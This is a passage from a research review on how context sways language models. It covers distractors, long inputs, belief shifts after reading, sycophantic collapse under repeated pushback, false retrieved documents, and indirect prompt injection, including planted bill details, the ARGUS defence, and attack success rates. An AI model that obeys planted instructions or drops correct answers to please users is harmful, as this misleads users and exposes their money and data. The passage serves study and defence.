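f = (m after patching − m with anchor) / (m in control − m with anchor),

which is 1 for complete recovery and 0 for none.

Keeping the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the gap for low anchors in the base Qwen model, but only 41% in the instruction-trained Llama model. The headline scores of 0.915 to 0.971 vary less because they average recovery over selections of every size, up to the whole model. Ranking whole components instead of connections gave scores of only 0.36 to 0.71, so the effect seems to depend more on pathways between components than on a few biased components.

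These pathways mostly linked attention blocks to each other, as we would expect if attention moves information between positions, but links to and from MLP blocks were more common than in the model as a whole. The pathways were mainly in the middle and later layers in Qwen, and earlier in Llama. Within a model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of the top connections, and connections selected using one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

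Selections did not always transfer between the base and instruction-trained models. Using the instruction-trained model's ranking in the base Qwen model reduced recovery from 92% to 29%. An engineer who wanted to weaken the pathway would therefore have to find it again after further training. Weakening it might also make the model worse at using relevant numbers. The control prompts replaced the anchor with Xs rather than a relevant number, so the pathway may carry any number that comes before the question.

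The study covers small models and a single format, and the effect depends on the format. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, low anchors lowered the expected answer and high anchors raised it on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options.

### Distracting passages

Longer irrelevant passages can do more than shift an estimate. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a benchmark, NoisyBench, from 11 existing tests of document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They gave seven reasoning models each question in four forms: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a "hard negative", which is a passage that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They removed distractors that turned out to be useful, which left 2,766 examples in each form. The average scores for five of the models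 were:

| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard negatives lowered performance the most in every model. The paper's headline figure, a fall of "up to 80%", comes from the small model in the last row, which was weak to begin with. Performance fell by between 30% and 44% in the other six models.

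These percentages also depend on the kind of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The small model's score on one test of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for much of its overall drop. With the ordinary mean of the same scores, the losses from hard negatives are still large, at about 45% for the small model and about 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

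Hard negatives cut Gemini's score from 84 to 33 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 88 to 83 on competition mathematics. Gemini may have found the distractors easier to ignore in mathematics because a model can work out the answer without outside text. But hard negatives also cut DeepSeek-R1's mathematics score from 76 to 41.

Lee and colleagues also argue that random text alone can make models misaligned. On a test of whether models express a drive to survive, a random chat history lowered Gemini's score from 84 to 54. Their main example, Gemini's fall from 94 to 60.5 on a test of social stereotyping, is weaker because their results list the 60.5 under hard negatives. With a random document, Gemini still scored 90 on that test.

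The researchers then gave the models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools improved performance when the questions had no distractors, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, the agent did worse than the same model without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that an idea from a distractor reappears in later steps of the plan and leads the agent to search for more irrelevant material. The garden-robot agent spread a wrong figure through its own notes in the same way.

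They also sorted the distractors by similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models reasoned at greater length. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning seems to come from their content. Longer distractors may still have reduced accuracy. The most similar distractors may have been mostly hard negatives, which could have misled the models in ways that a similarity score doesn't capture.

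Lee and colleagues measured one small model's attention on simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added, such as one giving a 46% probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model attended to the irrelevant sentence far more strongly when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have attended more broadly across the prompt because it was already failing to solve the problem.

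### Length and content

Adding a distractor also makes the context longer, but neutral filler can again be used to separate the effect of length from that of content. In a made-up example, a model answers 95% of questions correctly from a short prompt, 85% after someone adds 100,000 tokens of neutral filler, and 65% when a distractor replaces one sentence of the filler. The added length lowered accuracy by 10 points, and the distractor's content lowered it by another 20.

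However, the split depends on which change comes first. If the same distractor lowers the score by only 5 points in the short prompt, then adding it first gives 5 points to content and the remaining 25 to length. The two effects interact, so no single number fully describes either.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports tests of 18 models in which the task stays the same while the length of the input changes. Chroma makes search tools for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that shorter contexts work better, but it published its code. Most of the tests hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and ask a question that the needle answers. In one test, the question is what the best writing advice from a college classmate was, and the answer in the needle is to write every week.

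Chroma kept the needle (the passage containing the answer) and the question fixed while adding irrelevant text. Models did worse as the input grew, and the decline was steeper when the needle shared little wording with the question. Models did well with such needles on short inputs, so the task itself was not too hard for them. Moving the needle to any of 11 positions made no notable difference.

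In another test, models had to copy a list of one repeated word with a single different word in it, such as "apple" many times and "apples" once. This required no search, but accuracy still fell steadily as the list grew from 25 to 10,000 words. The model's output grows with the input in this task, so the result combines the effects of reading a long text and writing one.

Chroma also kept the length nearly constant and added sentences that almost answered the question, such as ones giving the best advice from a college professor or the worst advice from the classmate. Adding one such sentence lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further. Some did more harm than others, and the harm grew with the length of the haystack, which is the interaction described above.

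In the cleanest comparison, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack at random, keeping the length and the words the same, and all 18 models did better than with the original essays. This is surprising because a stray sentence might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma doesn't know why it happened. The filler in such an experiment is therefore never quite neutral. A researcher who used shuffled text as filler would measure a smaller effect of length than one who used whole essays.

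Chroma presents most of its results as charts with few exact figures, so the results show the direction of these effects more clearly than their size. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the size of the effects may be different in models released in 2026.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did much better with the short version, and letting them reason first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of length and content, since the full histories contained some distractors as well as unrelated talk.

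The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. One question asked how many days there were between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates. With distractors in the haystack, GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A benchmark may count both responses as failures, but an agent that admits it cannot find a date may search again, while one that invents an answer will probably use it in its next step.

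## Documents and arguments that change a model's stated views and actions

Most questions in those tests had a right answer, so the researchers could count errors. Agents also read books, reports and arguments on subjects people disagree about, and this reading can change which side a model takes.

### How Geng and colleagues measured a change of view

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ran a test in three stages. They asked a model for its views, gave it a task that added text to its context, and then asked the same questions again. By "belief" they mean what a model answers or does, and they leave its internal state to later work. The task in the middle was one of four:

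- debate, in which two models that start on opposite sides discuss how to answer a query
- persuasion, in which one model spends ten rounds trying to change another's position with an assigned technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy
- reading, in which the model reads and summarises a long document
- research, in which an agent searches the web for material about that document and writes a report.

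For debate and persuasion, the researchers used 30 safety queries, which some models answer and others refuse, and 30 moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let a street performance go ahead without its permit for amplified sound. They ran each query and dilemma three times. For reading and research, they used 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics, and 14 works, half conservative and half progressive. The works, each capped at 80,000 words, include Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and the first volume of Marx's *Capital*.

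They measured stated views by having the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. They also asked for a rating from 0 (full agreement with the opposing statement) to 100 (full agreement with the supporting one), and computed

shift = s · (rating after − rating before),

where s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. A positive shift is a move away from the model's original side, so going from 80 to 65 counts as +15.

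To measure behaviour, the researchers described a situation and asked what the model would do, or gave it tools and a job to finish. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classified each action by the side it favoured. In one job, the agent processed travellers at a border checkpoint and turned away an applicant who lacked documents. GPT-5-mini counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an agent with no opinion on immigration policy might do the same, so the action is only an indirect measure of a political view.

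### What changed after talking and after reading

The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, followed by the percentage of actions:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
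| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The persuasion column shows results for persuasion with facts, which changed more of GPT-5's stated views than any other technique. The other four techniques each changed between 60.8% and 65.7% of those views.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation from 2 to 10 rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated views changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. A test that stops after two rounds, or that only measures stated views, would miss part of the effect on an agent.

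Reading changed more of the model's stated views than researching a topic did. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. The shift generally grew as the model read further into two of the conservative works, from 5,000 tokens to 20,000 and then 80,000, but with two progressive works it came early or not at all.

Two of the reading figures need correcting. Grok 4's 27.2% is the average for all 14 works, not just for texts from the opposing position, as the paper's abstract says. Grok 4 changed about 34% of its answers after a conservative work and 20% after a progressive one. GPT-5's results for the individual works average 10.4%, not 13.5%.

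### How often answers change anyway

None of these figures shows how many answers would have changed without the added text. Geng and colleagues report no condition in which they simply asked twice, or put neutral text of the same length in between. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question with probability q. Two independent answers then differ with probability

2q(1 − q),

which is 9.5% when q is 0.95 and 18% when q is 0.9. A model that gave its usual answer nine times out of ten would "shift" more often than GPT-5 did after reading, with nothing to read.

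The research task can serve as a rough substitute for the missing control because it used the same 51 questions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated views after research, so random variation probably explains little of its shift after reading. Grok 4 changed 10.8% after research and 27.2% after reading, which suggests that reading accounts for about 16 points of the shift. These estimates are imprecise because research also adds text that could change the answers or make them steadier.

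The same comparison casts doubt on the results for actions. GPT-5 changed 10.1% of its actions after reading and 9.9% after research, and both figures could be mostly random variation. Grok 4 is an exception. After four of the conservative works, it changed sides on 59% to 70% of the tasks, compared with 10% to 23% after the progressive works. (These results average about 33% over all 14 works, although the paper's summary gives 23.3%.)

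The direction of the changes is better evidence that the texts mattered. Geng and colleagues report that reading moved every model's stated views towards the politics of the text. Most of the models' original answers were progressive, so random changes would have moved them towards the conservative side on balance. Random changes therefore can't explain why reading progressive works moved the answers further towards the progressive side.

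The debate and persuasion figures are harder to interpret, because Geng and colleagues picked queries on which models disagreed. Some disagreements may have arisen because one model happened to give an unusual answer. That model would often return to its usual answer when asked again, even without a debate.

Models also change their answers more easily on questions that are close calls for them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this in eleven commercial models by replaying the same transcript with and without a line of pushback from the user. On 240 short moral stories, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when a model's repeated answers were split than when they were unanimous. GPT-5's 54.7% figure would probably be lower on ordinary questions. In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers even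 without pushback, so the control was needed to isolate the user's influence.

The significance tests in the paper compare models and persuasion techniques with one another, so they don't show how often a model would have changed its answer without reading the text. Geng's later account for a general audience, AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), still cites significance tests as a sign that the shifts are not noise. It also describes Grok 4's reading as training, although the model's weights never changed.

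### When a change of view is learning

Even when a text clearly caused a change, the new view may be better than the old one. A model that has overlooked a consideration should revise its answer when another model points it out. On the Bayesian account, though, a model should change its view only as far as a text supplies new evidence. Kirk's and Marx's books are famous, and their arguments probably appeared many times in these models' training data, so a large shift after reading them is hard to defend as learning. Geng and colleagues tested one work at a time. A good further test would be to give a model both books, in both orders, and see whether it sides with the one it read last.

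Geng and colleagues tried to find out which part of a text matters. For each of ten political questions, they found the sentences most similar to it in meaning, then either masked those sentences or gave the model only those sentences. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading three conservative works in full, and the same share when they masked the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that a work's general framing drives the shift more than its specific information. If so, most of the shift is contamination, because a book's overall tone is not evidence about specific issues such as single-use plastics.

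However, Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it received only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either those sentences or the rest of the book was enough to change its answers. A long book repeats its main arguments, so masking 200 sentences may leave much of the same information in place.

Models may also use some of the same parts to learn from evidence and to give in to pressure without it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that methods for making models yield less to unsupported pressure often make them worse at revising answers on real evidence. The two behaviours relied on some of the same neurons and attention heads. Shapira and colleagues found a similar overlap when they zeroed weights that support deference to the user. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), older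 open models trained to resist users' wrong suggestions accepted only 27% to 47% of correct ones.

### False documents among search results

Learning and contamination are easier to tell apart on factual questions. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's context. If one of those documents makes a false claim and the model adopts it, the change is contamination.

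Retrieval can lower accuracy even when every document is genuine. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. The model was right 83.7% of the time with no documents and 77.6% of the time with unaltered ones. When the documents were irrelevant, it declined to answer every question, although it could evidently answer many of them without documents. Comparing false documents only with no documents would therefore overstate the harm done by the falsehoods, because the difference would include the loss that genuine documents also cause. Researchers also need to check the unaltered documents, because in an earlier version of the study a programming error left one corrupted passage in the baseline that was published as clean.

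*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) gave misleading documents to open and commercial models answering health questions. The documents led both kinds of model away from the established answers, and the effect depended on the mix of documents as well as the quality of each one. The models were more resistant on questions about COVID-19 than on general health, possibly because, the study suggests, their training data contained a great deal of misinformation about the pandemic. This would fit the earlier finding that models resist a false passage better when they are confident of the answer.

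The number of false documents matters when comparing such experiments. *ReliableRAG* (2026) gives the model three false documents for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer, so it measures the effects of falsehood and repetition together. Schuster and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tables showed that repetition alone can have a strong effect.

The documents in these experiments were deliberately false, but a page written in good faith could contain the same words and would affect a model in the same way. Honest mistakes may do less damage in practice, because people who make mistakes independently rarely all give the same wrong answer. But an honest mistake can still be very plausible. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the user suggested a wrong answer and, in one version, supported it with a mistaken solution that another model had produced.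 Some of the strongest models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were highly vulnerable to this.

### Pushback over many turns

Users often disagree with a model without offering evidence. A model that gives up a correct answer in response is showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

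Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested what happens when the user persists. They had a model play a confidently mistaken user for up to 25 turns. It read each reply, picked one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. The conversation began with one of 100 questions that assume a false fact, or one of 100 that assume a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as judge and recorded a collapse only if the model asserted the false claim in its own voice, without conditions. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5 and 25:

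| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct position at the start.

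A cumulative rate like this can never fall, because each conversation ends at the first collapse. Even if the model never collapsed, a judge that wrongly recorded a collapse in 1% of turns would produce a rate of 22% by turn 25. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that pressure makes a model more likely to collapse as a conversation goes on. On false facts, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 27% of its remaining conversations between turns 6 and 10, but in 17% between turns 21 and 25. The conversations that lasted longest were probably about the facts it knew best.

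How the user applied pressure had a large effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20% when four fixed follow-up messages replaced the adaptive user. Positions weakened after 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% to 26% for other kinds of tactic. However, the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so emotional appeals may have come when the model was already wavering.

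More turns of pressure don't always make a model yield more often. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), two of five multimodal models yielded less often in their reasoning under repeated pressure than under a single challenge. The difference was 26 points for Grok 4.2.

Models that gave way often still had the correct answer. In the four models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of collapses. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing that traffic lights use weight sensors as lying and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues infer that the models chose to please the user, but the reasoning is weaker evidence of why the models gave way than of whether they still had the correct answer.

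Scoring is another source of uncertainty. A person who checked 100 of the SPINE judge's verdicts agreed with 88. But in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026), one judge model marked 12.4% of turns in a set of false-premise conversations as changes of position, and another marked 39.2% of the same turns. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) reports that 50% to 99% of apparent retreats were deflections when the pushback didn't explicitly ask the model to reconsider. In a deflection, the model objected to the user's premise but kept its answer.

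### Whether correct pressure works better than incorrect pressure

SPINE's simulated user was always wrong, so the test cannot show whether a model that yields to pressure also accepts good corrections. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often four small open models corrected wrong answers and how often they abandoned right ones. After each multiple-choice answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With up to 1,024 tokens to reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%, so a test that allowed only short replies would have missed most of these corrections.

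The overall effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its original accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that it corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3-4B starts with an accuracy of 66%. It corrects 43.2% of its wrong answers (c) and changes 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones (k), so its accuracy rises by about 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). The break-even starting accuracy is c/(c + k), or 76% with these rates. A model with the same rates that started at 95% would lose about 11 points because it would have few wrong answers to correct.

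The user in this experiment never named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues found that naming one raised the rate at which small open models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly and the user named the right answer, it accepted the correction more than 95% of the time. But naming a wrong answer also made it more likely to give up a right one, so its high rate of accepting corrections doesn't show good judgement.

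Current models vary widely in how they respond to pressure to accept a wrong claim. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem. The student insisted it was wrong and said friends, a professor and the textbook all had a different answer. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases. The experiment had no neutral question for comparison, so some of these rejections may have had nothing to do with the pressure. The reported disagreement of three sources was also some evidence against the solution and a good reason to check it, but a model that had solved the problem could have done so and found no mistake.

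Huang and Zhang saw a similar contrast on arithmetic questions. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work. A single score for how often a model changes its answer would not distinguish these two behaviours.

### Whether newer models yield less

The evidence shows no steady improvement from older to newer models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, with no significant difference between the oldest and the newest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots sycophancy against release date for many models and finds a small upward trend since 2024 that could easily be chance (p = 0.136). However, it measures agreement and flattery rather than resistance to repeated pressure.

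The wording of the pushback can also determine whether a new model is an improvement. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, a user who stated the opposite view moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.9 points and its successor, Sonnet 5, by 25.5 points. A user who mildly questioned the answer without stating a view moved Sonnet 4.6 by 15.2 points and Sonnet 5 by only 4.0. Across ten models, the rankings for the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. Claude Opus 5 didn't move on these stories, even when its own answers were split. Because the stories have no agreed right answers, this stability might reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

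Results for a single model can also change over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. In the researchers' tests of ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface, the pattern of behaviour was the reverse of that in results from two months earlier.

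## Text written to steer the model that reads it

The users in those conversations argued with the model directly. Someone who never talks to a model can also influence it by planting text where the model will read it, such as on a web page, in an email or in a bill. The planted text can state a fact or give a command, such as to send out a private file.

A planted fact can settle something the user left open without giving the agent an order. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The user hasn't said how much to pay or to whom, so the agent takes both from the bill. If an attacker has changed the account number, the agent will pay the attacker while doing what the user asked. A planted recommendation works the same way. An agent choosing a garden robot for someone relies on what it reads about garden robots, and a seller may have written some of it.

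### Why planted facts are harder to detect

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a task context-dependent if the right action depends on what the agent reads while doing it, as with the bill. The paper argues that two common kinds of defence fail on such tasks.

Some defences compare each action with the user's request. ToolFilter, for instance, uses the request to select the tools the agent will need and blocks all the others. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a hidden note in the bill adds a "service charge" payable to another account, ToolFilter allows the extra payment because both payments use the money-transfer tool.

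Other defences tell the agent to treat everything it reads as data and never as instructions. But a user may ask the agent to do whatever Alice requested in her email, and an agent that followed the rule strictly couldn't do it. Like the instruction hierarchy, the rule also doesn't protect against a false account number, which isn't an instruction.

Weng and colleagues therefore check where each part of an action came from. Their program, ARGUS, works alongside the agent:

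1. It trusts the system prompt and the user's request, and derives from the request three limits on what the agent may do.
2. Whenever the agent reads something, a model splits the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. If a bill justifies a charge by citing a compliance policy that the agent never looked up, that passage is anomalous.
3. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces the details of the action back to the passages that support them.
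4. If a detail rests on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would support it.
5. ARGUS checks the whole action against the limits from step 1. It then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

Anomalous passages stay in the context. Many of them are harmless, and in early experiments the agent completed fewer tasks when the researchers deleted them all.

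### How well ARGUS worked

To test ARGUS, Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a set of 40 context-dependent tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. They combined each task with eight kinds of attack, which makes 320 samples. Two of the eight come closest to planting facts: one invents a condition that leads the agent to the wrong action, and the other supplies false evidence or criteria for a choice. Others plant text in saved memory or in messages from other agents. The table compares ARGUS with some of the other defences they tested (all figures are percentages):

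| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 92.5 | 38.4 |
| Markers around outside text | 34.7 | 92.5 | 40.6 |
| ToolFilter | 8.8 | 65.0 | 35.3 |
| MELON | 1.6 | 65.0 | 10.9 |
| ARGUS | 3.8 | 87.5 | 34.1 |

MELON, which reruns the agent with part of its input masked and compares the tool calls, stopped more attacks than ARGUS but also blocked a lot of legitimate work. ARGUS lowered the number of ordinary tasks completed from 37 to 35 out of 40, a drop of 5 percentage points. With so few tasks, the true drop could be noticeably larger or smaller. ARGUS also used 24% more tokens.

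The last column shows failures that the attack success rate doesn't count. With ARGUS, the agent still failed to complete the user's task in about two thirds of the attacked runs. An attack can disrupt the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal. For example, the agent may not pay the user's real bill even if a defense blocks the payment to the attacker.

Labelling the passages mattered most. When the researchers removed that step and treated everything the agent read as benign, the overall attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, and attacks that used invented conditions succeeded 47.5% of the time. Without the labels, ARGUS could still trace an action to a passage, but it had no basis for treating that passage as suspect.

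Weng and colleagues also had the people who built the samples rewrite each attack with full knowledge of ARGUS, including its prompts and its logs from the earlier run. The attacks' success rate rose only to 5.9%, but each final rewrite ran only once, and a persistent attacker would get more tries. The success rate rose most for false messages from other agents, from 2.5% to 15.0%, perhaps because such messages normally contain claims about what the user wants.

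ARGUS has no defence against a convincing forgery. In one failure, the only payment account the agent saw was the attacker's, listed on a forged invoice, so the payment was justified by everything the agent had read. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records and checks on who issued a document, which would verify the source as well as the reasoning. The garden-robot budget would probably have passed ARGUS's checks too, since the agent looked for a market figure and the website supplied one.

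### How often injections succeed

Both the agent and ARGUS ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the 28.8% is weak evidence about current models. Published rates for models from 2026 range from zero to 99%. The tests differ in the model, the number of attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker revises an attack after seeing it fail.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test with a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a competition organised by Gray Swan, a security company. People in the competition tried to make models cause serious harm, such as leaking private data. The card also reports a coding test in which an automated attacker, trained against earlier models on 40 scenarios, made 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models.

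In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 web tasks and could revise the injection each time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used a group of 16 cooperating AI agents, which could make up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report results from Gray Swan's independent tracker.

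| Test | Does the attacker adapt? | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fixed set | No | 1 | Opus 5 0.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% |
| Anthropic, fixed set | No | 15 | Opus 5 2.0%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Not stated in press reports | 15 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | No | 1 | GPT-5.5 0.5%, Sonnet 5 2.1% |
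| *BrowseSafe++* | Yes | 64 | Sonnet 5 30.7%, GPT-5.5 65.2% |
| Anthropic, coding | Yes, to earlier models | 200 | Sonnet 5 17.5%, Opus 5 32.5% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Yes | 150 | Gemini 4 Argon 13%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 66% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Yes | 320 | Gemini 4 Argon 34%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 90%, three open-weight models 99% |

**Attempts.** If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

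1 − (1 − p)^k.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with p = 3.1% and k = 15, this gives about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. This is probably because many attacks succeed in some scenarios and almost none in others, so further attempts at a hard scenario add little. More attempts can still make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

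The success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, which is the 32.5% in the table. Against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 23 scenarios.

These figures are for the models alone, with the reasoning mode on. When Anthropic added a separate check that inspects tool output for injected instructions, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell from 13 to 4 for Opus 5 but rose from 8 to 11 for another model, Mythos 5. The check is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so a difference of three scenarios in this test may well be due to chance.

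Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can rank models in the wrong order as well as understate how often attacks succeed. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5, but gave way about twice as often once the attacker could adapt. Fixed sets also tend to contain attacks that worked on weaker models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes the competition, notes that most of the successful attacks in its benchmark came from the more susceptible models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests no longer distinguish well between models.

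An attack's success also depends on the attacker's ability. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios at 150 attempts. The 13% in the table comes from using Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself. A model's measured resistance may therefore fall as attackers gain access to better models, even if the model itself doesn't change.

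Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% on Gray Swan's tracker and 34% in this study are compatible, because the two tests differed in the number of attempts and in other ways. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the safeguards outside the model. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as logging made-up health readings while the agent was booking a tutoring session, because they wanted to measure whether a model follows instructions in tool output at all, rather than whether it recognises dangerous ones. A model that would refuse to leak a password might still log the readings, so 34% probably overstates how often the same attacker could make it do serious harm.

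**What the attacker wants.** *BrowseSafe++* separates attacks that only have to change the agent's answer from those that have to change something in an application. Among adaptive attacks on Sonnet 5, 40.6% of those on its answers succeeded, compared with 7.9% of those that required a change in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. An agent that reliably refuses to send money to a stranger may still repeat a stranger's claim to its user, who may then act on it.

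OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol" but gives no rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet.

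Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely, so the rates for 200 or 320 attempts are probably pessimistic for any single target. But many agents can read the same web page. If 100,000 agents read it and the attack worked on 0.2% of them, it would hijack about 200.

### Hidden text in papers under review

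People also use models to review papers, grade answers and compare products. Whoever wrote the material usually wants a favourable verdict and controls much of what the model reads.

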